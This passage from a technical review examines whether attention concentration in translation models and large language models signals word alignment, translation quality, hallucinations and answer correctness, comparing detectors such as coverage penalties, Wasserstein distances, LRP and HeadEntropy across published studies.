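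The selected heads also did better than heads trained to match known word timings. *CrisperWhisper* fine-tunes Whisper with a loss that pushes chosen heads towards those timings. It scored 74.0 on TIMIT, against 83.3 for Yeh and colleagues' selection on the same transcripts. Using the correct alignments to choose the best head for each recording gave a score of about 90, close to the 91.0 of the Montreal Forced Aligner, a conventional program. Whisper's attention therefore contains good alignments, but selecting heads by how concentrated their attention is does not always find them.

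Training a model to output word times directly may work better than reading them from attention. Zolkepli (2026), in *Where Words Begin and End*, fine-tuned Whisper on 47 hours of speech with human-marked word boundaries. The fine-tuned model was more precise than the Montreal Forced Aligner on every English test, even with its encoder frozen. The decoder could thus learn to extract precise timings from an encoder not trained to mark them.

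Human annotators also disagree about where words begin and end. Zolkepli cites an earlier study in which four transcribers agreed exactly on only 43% of word boundaries and placed them 26 milliseconds apart on average. Once alignment error falls below 26 milliseconds, a better score may reflect the habits of particular annotators.

### Alignment in large language models

Decoder-only language models have no cross-attention, so any alignment between a text and its translation has to come from self-attention. *AlignAtt4LLM* (2026) extracts it from Gemma, an open Google model, for a system that translates speech before the speaker has finished. Another language model, GPT-5-mini, first aligns the words in sample texts with their translations. The researchers then score each Gemma head by how often its most-attended source token is the aligned one and keep the best eight for each language pair.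 These heads are few and cluster in a limited range of late layers.

In a diagnostic sample, 17% of the attention weight fell on the source text, 81% on other parts of the prompt, and 2% on draft text. The entropy of the full distribution would therefore carry very little information about alignment. The system uses only the attention on the source text to avoid committing to words that depend on speech it has not yet received.

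The method selects heads using known alignments rather than entropy, and those alignments come from GPT-5-mini instead of people. It shows that a few heads are useful for alignment, but not how closely they match human judgement.

Another approach, *TransAlign* (2025), builds a word aligner from the encoder of a translation model and so avoids the link between output and attention. In a test of transferring labels between languages, it averaged 75.1 across 11 African languages, compared with 73.7 and 69.2 for two other neural aligners. Along with the results from saliency and word removal, this suggests that translation models learn more about alignment than their attention weights show.

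### Agreement with people and faithfulness

Jacovi and Goldberg's objection to using human annotations to test faithfulness applies to human word alignments. The alignment links stay the same whichever model researchers test, so two models with very different internal computations can get the same alignment error rate (AER).

Attention can closely match human word alignments and still be an unfaithful explanation of the output. The model may put its largest weight on the aligned word but choose the output based mostly on other information, such as the words it has already produced. Li and colleagues found that about 30% of output words depended more on an earlier output word than on any source word. In "Zheng He is a world famous navigator", for example, the article "a" has no counterpart in the Chinese sentence, and the model predicted it mainly from "is". Cross-attention still has to distribute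 its full weight over the Chinese words.

Attention can also match human alignments poorly and still explain the model's behavior faithfully. If a model uses the subject to choose the form of a verb, an accurate heatmap should highlight the subject, but AER will count this as an error if the subject has the largest weight. Mishra cites a 2021 paper by Ferrando and Costa-jussà, which found that Transformer attention often misaligns words but still contains information about how the model balances the source against its own output.

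Ding and colleagues raise a further problem that better agreement with human alignments cannot solve. The model calculates its attention weights before it selects the next word, so two candidate words have the same weights even if they correspond to different source words. The weights may show which source words the model used, but they cannot explain why it ranked one candidate above the other. A saliency score can differ between the candidates because it is calculated from the probability of a specific word.

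Forced decoding adds to the difficulty because it measures attention while the model produces a translation it might not have chosen. In Ding and colleagues' experiments, AER was generally lower when the models translated freely, although the reference alignments for that test came from an automatic aligner.

Ding and colleagues themselves advise against using word alignment as a benchmark for explanation methods, because the correct links between words are often ambiguous. They recommend simpler tasks with a clear answer, such as subject-verb agreement.

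## Attention spread and errors in machine translation

On average, translations with more concentrated attention are slightly better. But the most serious errors, in which the output has little or nothing to do with the source, often come from a decoder that keeps attending to the same few source words. Concentration can therefore be a good or a bad sign, depending on the kind of error and on whether it is measured at single steps or over the whole translation.

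### A confidence score built from attention

Quality estimation is the task of judging a translation without a human reference to compare it with. Rikters and Fishel (2017), in *Confidence through Attention*, attempted it using only the attention weights of recurrent translation models. Their score adds three penalties. The first is the coverage deviation penalty:

$$\text{CDP} = -\frac{1}{J}\sum_{j}\ln\Big(1+\big(1-\sum_i \alpha_{ij}\big)^2\Big)$$

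Here $\alpha_{ij}$ is the attention weight on source word $j$ when the model produces output word $i$, and $J$ is the number of source words. The penalty is zero if every source word receives a total weight of 1 over the whole translation. A total well below 1 suggests that the model skipped the word, and a total well above 1 suggests that it translated the word more than once.

The second penalty, which Rikters and Fishel call the absentmindedness penalty, is the negative average entropy of the attention distributions. The third applies the same idea to the source side and penalises a source word whose attention comes from many output words.

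The table gives the first two penalties for three imaginary decoders that translate five words into five.

| Decoder | Coverage deviation | Absentmindedness |
|---|---|---|
| Visits the five words in turn | 0 | 0 |
| Stuck on one word | −1.12 | 0 |
| Spreads its weight evenly at every step | 0 | −1.61 |

Like step-averaged attention, coverage distinguishes the decoder that works through the sentence from the one that is stuck.

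The full score worked well on some clear cases. A good translation of a sentence about a kind man with a big heart scored −2.02. The model turned a report of traffic accidents in Latvia into a sentence about the European Year of Intercultural Dialogue, and that translation scored −5.85.

The score did much worse on a larger sample. Volunteers compared two systems' translations of 200 sentences in each direction between English and Latvian. Rikters and Fishel used Kendall's tau to measure agreement between the score and the volunteers. They calculated it here as the share of pairs in which the volunteers preferred the translation with the better score, minus the share in which they preferred the other one.

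| Direction | Coverage | Output entropy | Source-side entropy | Full score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English to Latvian | 0.099 | 0.123 | 0.074 | 0.086 |
| Latvian to English | −0.012 | −0.200 | −0.153 | −0.153 |

A tau of −0.200 means that the translation with more concentrated attention was worse in 60% of the pairs. The samples are small, so the sign change between translation directions may be partly due to chance, but the results in neither direction support using attention entropy alone to choose between translations.

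Rikters and Fishel suggest that their score penalises free translations too heavily. The volunteers rated one output highly, but it scored only −3.45 because it did not follow the source word by word and some of its function words had no clear counterpart. This fits Ghader and Monz's finding that attention for verbs is diffuse even when the model predicts them well.

The score was still useful in some applications. Rikters and Fishel machine-translated millions of news sentences as extra training data and kept the half with the better scores. For Latvian to English, training with this half instead of all the extra data raised BLEU on the test set from 13.81 to 14.83. For English to Latvian, filtering lowered BLEU from 13.50 to 12.76.

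They also used the score to choose between the outputs of two systems. This raised BLEU from 13.80 to 14.79 for English to Latvian, where the systems were about equally good. For German to English, where one system was clearly better, the selection scored 27.06, below the 30.53 of the better system alone. The score is risky for comparing models because a poorly trained model's attention can be more concentrated when it produces a bad translation than a good model's is when it produces a decent one.

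Attention-based confidence scores can also be misleadingly high when a model copies source words into the output without translating them. Each output word tends to attend to the source word it copies, which produces a one-to-one pattern. *Debugging Neural Machine Translations* (2018) gives an example with a confidence score of 95%. Adding a penalty for similarity between source and output reduced it to 25%.

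### Professional ratings for six language pairs

Fomicheva, Sun and colleagues (2020), in *Unsupervised Quality Estimation for Neural Machine Translation*, ran a larger test on Transformers. They translated Wikipedia sentences for six language pairs, whose training data ranged from 23.7 million sentence pairs for English–German to 564,000 for Nepali–English. Professional translators rated each translation from 0 to 100. The test set for each language pair had 1,000 sentences with six ratings each.

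Fomicheva and colleagues averaged the attention entropy over the output words for each head in each layer. They then tried the average over all heads, the lowest value of any head, and the value of the head whose entropy correlated best with the ratings.

They compared these with two measures based on the probabilities the model gives its own output words. One is the average log probability. The other is the mean of that average over 30 runs with dropout, which switches off a random selection of the network's units in each run. If the model's confidence depends on a few units, dropout tends to lower it.

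The table shows Pearson correlations with the ratings. The sign of entropy is reversed, so a positive correlation means sharper attention goes with better translations.

| Language pair | Entropy, average of heads | Entropy, lowest head | Entropy, best head | Output probability | Output probability with dropout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sinhala–English | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.26 | 0.40 | 0.46 |
| Nepali–English | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.38 | 0.48 | 0.56 |
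| Estonian–English | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.42 | 0.49 | 0.64 |
| Romanian–English | 0.38 | 0.52 | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.69 |
| English–German | 0.09 | 0.00 | 0.24 | 0.21 | 0.26 |
| English–Chinese | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.17 | 0.26 | 0.32 |

Average entropy correlates positively with the ratings in every case, but it accounts for at most 14% of their variation. Output probability with dropout accounts for between 7% and 48%, and it correlates more strongly with the ratings than any attention measure does for all six pairs.

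Fomicheva and colleagues give two reasons for the weak result. Words in different languages do not correspond one to one, so high entropy does not always mean a poor translation. Different heads in a Transformer also do different things, so averaging them may hide the useful ones. The much better results for the best head support the second explanation, but finding that head requires human ratings. Choosing the best of many heads also exaggerates its correlation with those ratings unless researchers select it on one set of ratings and test it on another.

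The low figures for English–German have another cause. Half the translations scored at least 88.7, so their quality varied little, and every method predicted it badly.

Sentence length may account for some of the correlation. Fomicheva and colleagues did not divide entropy by its maximum, which rises with length, and their sentences ranged from 50 to 150 characters. If the longest had three times as many tokens as the shortest, its maximum entropy would be 1.10 nats higher. Longer sentences may also be harder to translate, which would link entropy to quality even if attention spread were unrelated to errors among sentences of equal length. Repeating the analysis on such sentences would test this.

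### Hallucinations and static attention

In machine translation, a hallucination is an output whose content is detached from the source. *Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation* (Agarwal, Wong-Fannjiang and colleagues, 2018; cited in later papers as Lee and colleagues) showed that many common model designs can produce hallucinations, and that these are accompanied by distinctive patterns in the attention matrix. The researchers triggered the errors by inserting a random token into the source. In the recurrent models they examined, the decoder seemed to rely on a small group of source tokens throughout the translation. This pattern is called static attention because the weights barely change from one output word to the next.

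In *The Curious Case of Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation*, Raunak, Menezes and Junczys-Dowmunt (2021) linked hallucinations to memorised training examples. They trained ten German-to-English Transformers on different random parts of a dataset. They counted a sentence as memorised if models trained on it translated it much better than models not trained on it. When they put a common word in front of each of the 100 most memorised sentences, 51 produced hallucinations, compared with one of 100 random sentences.

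Attention entropy averaged 1.85 for the memorised sentences and 2.70 for the random ones, or about 6 and 15 effective positions. The last source token received 35% of the weight in the memorised sentences and 25% in the random ones. The entropies are not adjusted for sentence length, so a difference in length could explain part of the gap. The figures also describe sentences prone to hallucination, not the hallucinations themselves.

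Hallucinations may begin in the encoder rather than in attention. Yan, Meng and Zhou (2022) used probes to study them and linked them to fragile cross-attention but also to poor encoders, especially the vectors that represent words before the encoder adds context. They also found that cross-attention corrects some of the encoder's errors.

By then, many researchers believed that heavy attention to the end-of-sentence token was a sign of hallucination. Guerreiro, Voita and Martins (2022), in *Looking for a Needle in a Haystack*, tested this with a German-to-English Transformer on clean text. They applied several error detectors to about 1.3 million translations and had professional translators check 3,415 outputs, most of which at least one detector had marked as suspicious. The translators judged 2,048 to be correct and found ordinary errors in 1,073. The other 294 were hallucinations, which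 the study divides into three types:

- **Fully detached** (118): the output has no connection to the source. A German sentence about moving into a room and admiring the view became "The staff were very friendly and helpful."
- **Strongly detached** (90): the output keeps some link to the source. A complaint about the price of public transport in Stockholm became a description of a hotel there.
- **Oscillatory** (86): the output repeats words or phrases.

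Almost all the translations with the most attention on the end-of-sentence token were correct. The token may simply have acted as an attention sink.

A second attention measure, the share of source words that receive a total weight below 0.2 over the whole translation, did much better. Among the measures that need no reference translation, only the average log probability of the output words detected more hallucinations. Log probability also flagged most of the hallucinations that this attention measure found, so Guerreiro, Voita and Martins recommend using log probability instead.

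The share of ignored words depends on the length of the output relative to the source, as well as on how concentrated the attention is. Each output word distributes a total weight of 1 across the source words, so a five-word output for a 30-word source gives each source word 0.17 on average. Even uniform attention would leave every source word below the threshold. This explains why the measure also flagged translations that were incomplete but had ordinary diagonal attention.

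### Distance from normal attention

Guerreiro and colleagues used the same 3,415 translations to test detectors based on optimal transport. The first, Wass-to-Unif, measures the Wasserstein distance between a uniform distribution and the last layer's attention averaged over decoding steps. It flags a translation as a hallucination if this distance is above a threshold, so it catches translations in which the decoder attends to few source words overall.

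A uniform pattern is a crude standard for normal attention, so a second detector, Wass-to-Data, compares each translation's attention pattern with those of good translations. Guerreiro and colleagues collected patterns from the 250,000 translations that scored best on COMET, an automatic quality measure. For each new translation, they take up to 1,000 of these patterns from outputs of similar length and average the distances to the four nearest. This detector uses the Wasserstein-1 distance, which depends on where in the source the attention weight falls.

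A third detector, Wass-Combo, uses the distance from uniform when that distance is extremely high, and otherwise uses the comparison with good translations. The table shows AUROC for hallucinations of each type.

| Detector | All | Fully detached | Strongly detached | Oscillatory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of ignored source words | 0.79 | 0.96 | 0.77 | 0.60 |
| Wass-to-Unif | 0.80 | 0.96 | 0.72 | 0.70 |
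| Wass-to-Data | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.78 | 0.88 |
| Wass-Combo | 0.87 | 0.97 | 0.79 | 0.86 |
| Output probability | 0.83 | 0.96 | 0.80 | 0.71 |
| LaBSE | 0.92 | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.85 |

LaBSE, a separate model that compares the meanings of sentences in different languages, was the best detector overall. But Wass-Combo did slightly better on oscillatory output and needs no second model.

Attention concentration is an excellent sign of fully detached output but a mediocre one for the other two types of hallucination. Part of Wass-to-Data's improvement on oscillatory hallucinations comes from output length rather than attention. Repetition makes a translation too long for its source, so it looks abnormal when compared with good translations of the same length. Without the length filter, Wass-to-Data's overall AUROC fell from 0.84 to 0.81.

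A detector with a high AUROC can still raise many false alarms. To catch 90% of the hallucinations, Wass-Combo also has to flag 48% of the other translations. In this collection, about 265 of the 1,750 flagged outputs, or 15%, are hallucinations. Hallucinations are much rarer in ordinary use, but most of the other translations in the collection were chosen because they looked suspicious, so the false alarm rate on ordinary text may be quite different.

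The detector also misses outputs that copy the source exactly, because their attention follows the normal diagonal. Copied text received high confidence in *Debugging Neural Machine Translations* for the same reason. Guerreiro and colleagues point out that comparing the output with the source would easily catch these cases.

### Relevance and attention disagree

The number of words a decoder attends to may differ from the number that influence its output. Xu and colleagues examined this by comparing raw attention with layerwise relevance propagation (LRP), which traces the output back to the source words.

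The researchers added spelling mistakes, capital letters or an extra token to English sentences and looked for cases where a reasonable Chinese translation turned into a completely different one. They found 2,200 pairs of normal and hallucinated outputs. Because both outputs in a pair come from nearly the same source, differences between source sentences cannot explain the results.

Xu and colleagues measured two properties:

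- **The high-contribution ratio** is the share of source words whose average contribution exceeds a threshold. They expected hallucinations to have a lower ratio, meaning that the model relies on fewer words.
- **Staticity** is how little the contributions change during the translation. They divide the output into segments of one, two or three words, average the contributions within each segment, and calculate the cosine similarity between neighbouring segments. They keep the highest result of the three segment lengths.

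Staticity is 1 when the decoder's attention stays on one word and 0 when it moves to a new word at every step. The longer segments detect loops: if attention alternates between two words, neighbouring steps have nothing in common, but neighbouring two-word segments are identical.

The table shows the difference between hallucinated and normal outputs, measured in standard deviations. Outputs in the repetitive group contain loops, while those in the fluent group read like normal text.

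| Measure | Repetitive hallucinations | Fluent hallucinations |
|---|---|---|
| High-contribution ratio, attention | −1.03 | +0.51 |
| High-contribution ratio, LRP | −1.05 | −1.13 |
| Staticity, attention | +1.92 | −1.10 |
| Staticity, LRP | +3.16 | +2.16 |

The two methods agree on repetitive hallucinations but give opposite results for fluent ones. LRP shows the model relying on fewer source words and reusing the same ones, while attention shows more words above the threshold and a pattern that changes more than in a normal translation. Someone reading the attention heatmap of a fluent hallucination could easily conclude that the decoder was using the source properly.

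One possible reason is that an encoder vector contains information from many words, so attention can move between positions while the information that affects the output still comes from the same few words. Xu and colleagues did not test this explanation.

The opposite signs for the high-contribution ratio call for some caution because the choice of threshold can determine the sign. Xu and colleagues scale the contributions so that their average is 1, then choose the threshold that gives the largest difference, separately for attention and for LRP. Suppose one model uses five words equally, so each has a scaled contribution of 1, while another puts 90% on one word, which then has 4.5. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 1.5 lowers the first model's ratio from 100% to 0% but leaves the second's at 20%, so the sign of the difference reverses. The +0.51 is therefore weak evidence that attention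 was more dispersed in fluent hallucinations. Staticity has no such threshold, and it shows the same disagreement between attention and LRP.

The experiment also showed that the source contributed slightly more to hallucinations than to normal translations, which counts against the common belief that a hallucinating model ignores the source and relies on its own earlier output. The extra contribution came mainly from the beginning of the sentence. The end-of-sentence token supplied 10.8% of the source contribution in hallucinations and 11.2% in normal outputs, which counts against another common belief, that this token dominates.

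Xu and colleagues then trained small classifiers on the altered sentences and tested how well they detected natural hallucinations in 423 German–English and 408 English–Chinese translations that people had checked. The classifiers' inputs were staticity and the contributions of the first and last source words.

| Signal | AUROC, German–English | AUROC, English–Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.701 | 0.686 |
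| LRP | 0.914 | 0.965 |
| LRP without staticity | 0.766 | 0.800 |
| Output probability | 0.377 | 0.498 |

Static use of the source is therefore a good sign of hallucination, but LRP detects it much better than attention does. The classifier's false alarms were most common for translations that made no sense but still followed the source.

Output probability failed completely as a hallucination detector for Xu and colleagues, although it was among the best for Guerreiro, Voita and Martins. The difference probably comes from the texts. Xu and colleagues used legal documents and TED talks, which differ from the models' training data. They found that the models gave low probabilities to faithful translations with rare words and high probabilities to hallucinations made of common words. Guerreiro, Voita and Martins used text similar to the training data and chose some of their examples for their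 low probability.

### The signal layer by layer

Onyshchuk and colleagues returned to the German–English collection in June 2026 and measured attention in all six decoder layers instead of only the last. They compared 324 hallucinations with 2,882 translations that they call "confirmed-correct". The original annotators judged only 2,048 translations to be correct, so at least 834 in the second group must contain other errors. The study therefore compares hallucinations with both correct translations and those with less severe errors.

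The distances below are averages over the layers.

| Measure | Hallucinations | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|
| Distance of attention from uniform | 0.296 | 0.249 |
| Variation of that distance | 0.090 | 0.104 |
| Movement between neighbouring steps | 0.082 | 0.124 |

Hallucinating decoders had higher concentration scores and moved their attention about a third less. The table, the paper's discussion and the detector of Guerreiro and colleagues all indicate that high concentration is a warning sign of hallucination, although two passages in the paper say that low concentration is.

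Concentration detected fully detached output well, with an AUROC of 0.937 over all layers. In the last layer, the results were much worse than those that Guerreiro and colleagues obtained from the same model and almost the same translations:

| Hallucination type | Guerreiro, last layer | Onyshchuk, last layer | Onyshchuk, all layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully detached | 0.96 | 0.75 | 0.94 |
| Strongly detached | 0.72 | 0.46 | 0.63 |
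| Oscillatory | 0.70 | 0.37 | 0.57 |

An AUROC of 0.37 means oscillatory hallucinations usually had lower concentration scores than the comparison group. Onyshchuk and colleagues attribute this to the last layer, where attention is always highly concentrated and so cannot separate good output from bad. That could explain an AUROC near 0.5, but not one well below it, or why Guerreiro and colleagues got useful results from the same layer.

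### Does position in the sentence explain the difference?

Guerreiro and colleagues average the attention before computing Wass-to-Unif and ignore position, whereas Onyshchuk and colleagues compute a distance for each step, taking position into account, and then average the distances.

A simple calculation, which is in neither paper, shows the effect these choices can have. It uses a long sentence, with positions running from 0 at the first word to 1 at the last. The small distances in Onyshchuk and colleagues' results suggest that they rescale positions this way, although their formula does not include this step. All three decoders in the table put all their attention weight on one word at each step.

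| Distance and order of averaging | Moves steadily through the source | Stuck in the middle | Stuck at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position ignored, attention averaged first (Guerreiro) | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Position ignored, distances averaged | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Position counted, attention averaged first | 0 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Position counted, distances averaged (Onyshchuk) | 0.33 | 0.25 | 0.50 |

If the attention is averaged first, a stuck decoder always scores higher than a moving one. If position is ignored but the distances are averaged, all three score the same, which would give an AUROC of 0.5. Only the combination that Onyshchuk and colleagues use can score a stuck decoder lower than a moving one, and it does so whenever the decoder is stuck in the middle 58% of the sentence.

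This could produce both unexpected results. If fully detached hallucinations often attend to punctuation near the end, they score high. If oscillatory ones return to words in the middle, they score lower than a correct translation with equally sharp attention. The comparison group's average distance in the last layer was 0.328, close to the 0.33 of the steadily moving decoder. The match may be a coincidence, because real attention is less sharp than in this example.

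Position could also account for the overall difference between 0.296 and 0.249. If a moving decoder instead spent 28% of its steps on the last word, its average distance would rise by 0.047 without its attention becoming any sharper. The distance also varies less for a stuck decoder because it stays in one place, so the lower variation is not separate evidence of sharper attention.

The same problem affects another of Onyshchuk and colleagues' findings. They report that normal translations begin with an exploratory phase of low concentration and fast-moving attention, and that hallucinations lack this phase from the first step. They suggest that this difference could help stop a bad translation early. But a decoder that moves from the first word to the last starts at a distance of 0.50, drops to 0.25 in the middle and returns to 0.50, even if its attention is perfectly sharp throughout. Some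 of the apparent exploration may therefore come from the measure.

Position cannot explain everything, because it does not affect the entropy of how often each word receives the most weight. Onyshchuk and colleagues found that this entropy was close to zero in every layer for fully detached hallucinations, so the same word almost always received the most weight. In the third layer, the comparison group's entropy was 1.77 nats, equivalent to about six words receiving the most weight equally often. This entropy measure gave the best AUROC for fully detached output, 0.957, but only 0.508 for oscillatory output.

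The evidence for static attention in fully detached hallucinations is therefore strong. There is much less evidence that attention is sharper at each step, because attention in a correct translation may be just as sharp while it moves through the source. Measuring ordinary entropy at each step, on sentences of equal length, would settle this. Repeating the last-layer analysis with all four combinations in the table would show how much of the disagreement comes from position.

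### From translation to summaries

Static attention is a sign that the decoder is no longer using the source. Errors in summaries are often different, because a model can attend to the right sentence and still misstate its content, for example by reversing who did what.

Onyshchuk and colleagues tested their concentration score on 1,116 news summaries from AggreFact, a benchmark in which each summary is labeled as faithful or unfaithful to its article. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on faithful and unfaithful summaries, so guessing gives 50%.

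| Detector | CNN/DailyMail | XSum |
|---|---|---|
| Attention in T5-base | 57.2% | 57.6% |
| Attention in Flan-T5-large | 55.6% | 61.4% |
| MiniCheck, trained to check facts | 69.9% | 74.3% |

Even 57% is probably too high, since the decision threshold was chosen on the test summaries. A classifier trained on attention measures from CNN/DailyMail reached only 44.2% on XSum, which is worse than guessing. CNN/DailyMail summaries mostly reuse sentences from the article, while XSum summaries rephrase it heavily, so the same attention pattern may mean different things in the two collections.

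In a separate test with 100 CNN/DailyMail articles, attention in each of T5-base's 12 decoder layers was as concentrated for summaries that overlapped little with the reference as for those that overlapped a lot.

Onyshchuk and colleagues conclude that attention can show when a model fails to retrieve information but not when it misuses it. The results fit this explanation, but the test has another weakness. T5-base and Flan-T5-large supplied attention weights for the same summaries, so at least one of them was processing text it had not generated. Its attention shows how it processes a finished summary, but the system that made the mistake may have attended to the article quite differently.

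## Attention spread and correct answers in large language models

Large language models often spread their attention slightly more when they answer wrongly than when they answer correctly. But the difference disappears in some models and reverses in others, and answer length may account for part of it. Studies from 2026 report AUROC values between 0.49 and 0.95 for detectors based on attention spread. The highest values come from trained classifiers or from answers that the model did not write.

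When a translation model keeps attending to the same word, its output is usually no longer based on the source text. Many questions for a language model come with no source text, so the model has to recall the answer from training. For these questions, a sign of error would have to indicate whether the model learned the fact, rather than whether it is attending to the right sentence.

### Attention that training has settled

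Ostmeier and colleagues hypothesize that if a fact appeared often in the training data, training has already adjusted the attention patterns needed to recall it, and more training would barely change them. They measure this stability with the trace of the softmax Jacobian, which is low when attention is concentrated. Their method, HeadEntropy, therefore predicts that answers produced with diffuse attention are more likely to be wrong.

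Ostmeier and colleagues illustrate the idea with a parent who asks whether a feverish child weighing 24 kg can have a 500 mg aspirin tablet. The model recommends half a tablet, which suits the child's weight, but doctors avoid giving aspirin to feverish children because of its link to Reye's syndrome. The researchers suggest that the model attends sharply to the weight when calculating the dose, while the attention that should connect the weight to the warning stays diffuse. They give no measurements for this example.

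The researchers tested the hypothesis on OLMo-2-1B, a small open model whose developers released versions saved during training. They measured attention in five of these versions on 1,000 trivia questions with their correct answers. For each step from one version to the next, they ranked the questions by how much probability the correct answer gained, then compared the top 10%, the bottom 10%, and the middle 80%.

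The trace fell by 0.0035 more for the most-learned questions than for the middle group, while the least-learned questions changed about as much as the middle group. The result is in the predicted direction and very unlikely to be due to chance, but the effect is tiny on a scale from 0 to 1. It also concerns how well a model has learned an answer rather than whether the answer is true. A model can learn a popular misconception as thoroughly as a fact, and its attention should then settle in the same way.

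### An average that needs no training

HeadEntropy averages the trace over all heads and tokens in a section of text, such as the answer. It needs no labelled examples, and the researchers fixed its direction in advance. They tested it with five models on trivia (TriviaQA), questions about supplied passages (HotpotQA), medical exams (MedMCQA), claim checking (FEVER) and mathematics (MATH). The table compares its AUROC with those of other scores that need no training.

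| Score | TriviaQA | HotpotQA | MedMCQA | FEVER | MATH | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HeadEntropy | 0.693 | 0.668 | 0.806 | 0.632 | 0.879 | 0.736 |
| LLM-Check attention score | 0.659 | 0.616 | 0.721 | 0.549 | 0.882 | 0.685 |
| Certainty stated by the model | 0.657 | 0.621 | 0.689 | 0.619 | 0.688 | 0.655 |
| Next-token entropy | 0.609 | 0.657 | 0.684 | 0.578 | 0.700 | 0.646 |
| Lookback Lens | 0.719 | 0.596 | 0.596 | 0.645 | 0.376 | 0.586 |

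HeadEntropy has the best average and ranks first or second on every dataset. This result is the best evidence that sharper attention goes with correct answers, because no classifier could decide afterwards whether sharper attention counted for or against correctness.

But the result depends heavily on the model:

| Score | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-32B | Gemma-4-12B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
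| HeadEntropy | 0.815 | 0.821 | 0.800 | 0.733 | 0.536 |
| LLM-Check attention score | 0.769 | 0.743 | 0.691 | 0.740 | 0.501 |
| Next-token entropy | 0.580 | 0.628 | 0.576 | 0.706 | 0.723 |

Three of the five models belong to the Qwen3 family, which raises the average. On Gemma, two other scores did slightly better than HeadEntropy. On Llama, HeadEntropy was little better than guessing, and Ostmeier and colleagues leave the reason open.

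Llama's attention does contain information about whether its answers are correct. A classifier trained on the separate values for each head reached an AUROC of 0.879 on TriviaQA and 0.858 on HotpotQA. The plain average probably fails because sharper attention is associated with correct answers in some of Llama's heads and with wrong ones in others.

Such classifiers do not transfer well. Across all models, they averaged 0.867 on the dataset their training examples came from, but on other datasets they did no better than the untrained average. A classifier that used the models' internal vectors instead of attention did about as well on familiar data, with 0.868. The paper gives conflicting figures for that classifier on new data, 0.739 in the main results and 0.62 in an appendix, so it is unclear whether attention has an advantage there.

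### Long and unfinished answers

Ostmeier and colleagues do not control for length, which could explain much of the pattern. The Qwen and Gemma models wrote out their reasoning before they answered, while Llama answered directly. The researchers limited responses to 768 tokens and removed those that hit the limit from the training data but not from the test data.

A response that hits the token limit before giving an answer counts as wrong and has the maximum length. On MedMCQA, Qwen3-8B's reasoning averaged 505 tokens and only 39% of its answers were correct, so many responses may have hit the limit.

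A longer sequence raises the trace even if a head stays equally selective. If one token's score is 5 points higher than all the others, which are equal, the trace is 0.89 when the head can see 300 tokens and 0.97 when it can see 800. HeadEntropy could therefore be detecting long or unfinished reasoning instead of uncertain knowledge. This would fit its high scores on medicine and mathematics and its failure on Llama. Measuring the AUROC of length alone, and repeating the test without unfinished responses, would show how much of the 0.736 remains.

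Length is a strong baseline for detecting errors in ordinary question answering too. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) found that wrong answers tend to be longer than correct ones. Across two models and three datasets, the length of a single answer detected errors with an AUROC of 0.64 to 0.73 when the prompt included example questions. Semantic entropy, which compares the meanings of ten sampled answers, reached 0.70 to 0.85.

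### Probes and the direction of the effect

van Dijk's results look stronger than HeadEntropy's. The method calculates how far each head's attention is from uniform, using KL divergence, and averages this over the tokens of the answer. A probe then predicts from these averages whether the answer is correct. The probe uses lasso regression, which gives many heads a coefficient of zero and so selects the most useful ones.

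| Dataset | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen3-4B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 0.906 | 0.906 | 0.891 |
| TriviaQA | 0.835 | 0.846 | 0.835 |
| HotpotQA | 0.804 | 0.796 | 0.778 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 0.767 | 0.945 | 0.789 |

These figures do not show that sharper attention means a more accurate answer, because the probe can give any head a positive or negative coefficient. Consider two imaginary heads and their KL divergences:

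| | Correct answers | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Head A | 3 | 2 |
| Head B | 2 | 3 |
| Average of A and B | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| A minus B | 1 | −1 |

A probe that subtracts B from A separates correct from incorrect answers perfectly (AUROC of 1), even though average sharpness is the same for both. Van Dijk therefore warns that the signal can't be reduced to a rule such as "high divergence in a particular head implies an incorrect answer".

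The probe's choice of heads also varied, with no single head selected on all four datasets and no head position selected in all three models. Removing the 50 most influential heads from the features for Llama on TriviaQA raised the AUROC slightly, from 0.858 to 0.872. The information seems to be spread over many heads that partly duplicate each other.

Van Dijk found the opposite of what HeadEntropy predicts. For each answer, van Dijk took the 90th, 95th and 99th percentiles of the KL divergence. All three were higher for wrong answers, with the largest gap at the 99th, so the most extreme moments of concentration were more typical of wrong answers. The paper's hypothesis is hard to refute because it allows for both directions. A model may concentrate on a misleading token, or it may spread its attention because it has not identified the relevant tokens.

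Differences in answer length might make attention in wrong answers look more diffuse by one measure and more concentrated by another. Suppose a head spreads its weight evenly over 10 of 50 visible tokens in a short answer and over 14 of 100 in a long one. Its entropy rises from 2.30 to 2.64 nats, so it looks more diffuse. Its KL divergence from uniform also rises, from 1.61 to 1.97 nats, so it looks more concentrated. If wrong answers are longer, studies using these two measures could report opposite findings that don't actually conflict.

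Van Dijk tested length alone for Llama on TriviaQA, got an AUROC of 0.36, and treated this as weak evidence of a reversed relationship. But reversing the direction turns 0.36 into 0.64, so shorter answers were correct noticeably more often. A probe can use this because KL divergence depends on length. The test did not cover GSM8K, where Qwen reached its 0.945 and a limit of 256 tokens could have cut off long solutions.

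Question difficulty accounts for another part of the signal. When van Dijk measured attention only on the prompt, before the model had written anything, the probe still reached 0.767, compared with 0.871 for the answer alone. The probe may partly detect questions that the model usually gets wrong.

Van Dijk also reports that extreme concentration falls mostly on names, which make up 73% of the words in the top 1%. However, names make up 67% of the whole sample of 1,445 words, and the top 1% is only about 15 words, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

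### Answers the model did not write

*Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (Aiersilan, 2026) controls for question difficulty by pairing a true and a false answer to the same question, so a score that depends only on the question cannot tell the two apart. The benchmarks supplied both answers, and the models took them as input rather than generating them.

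Aiersilan calculated the entropy of the last answer token's attention and averaged it over the heads in each of three layers: the first, middle and last. The models were compressed versions of Llama, Mistral and Qwen, tested on 400 items per dataset. The table gives the AUROC of the best of the three layers.

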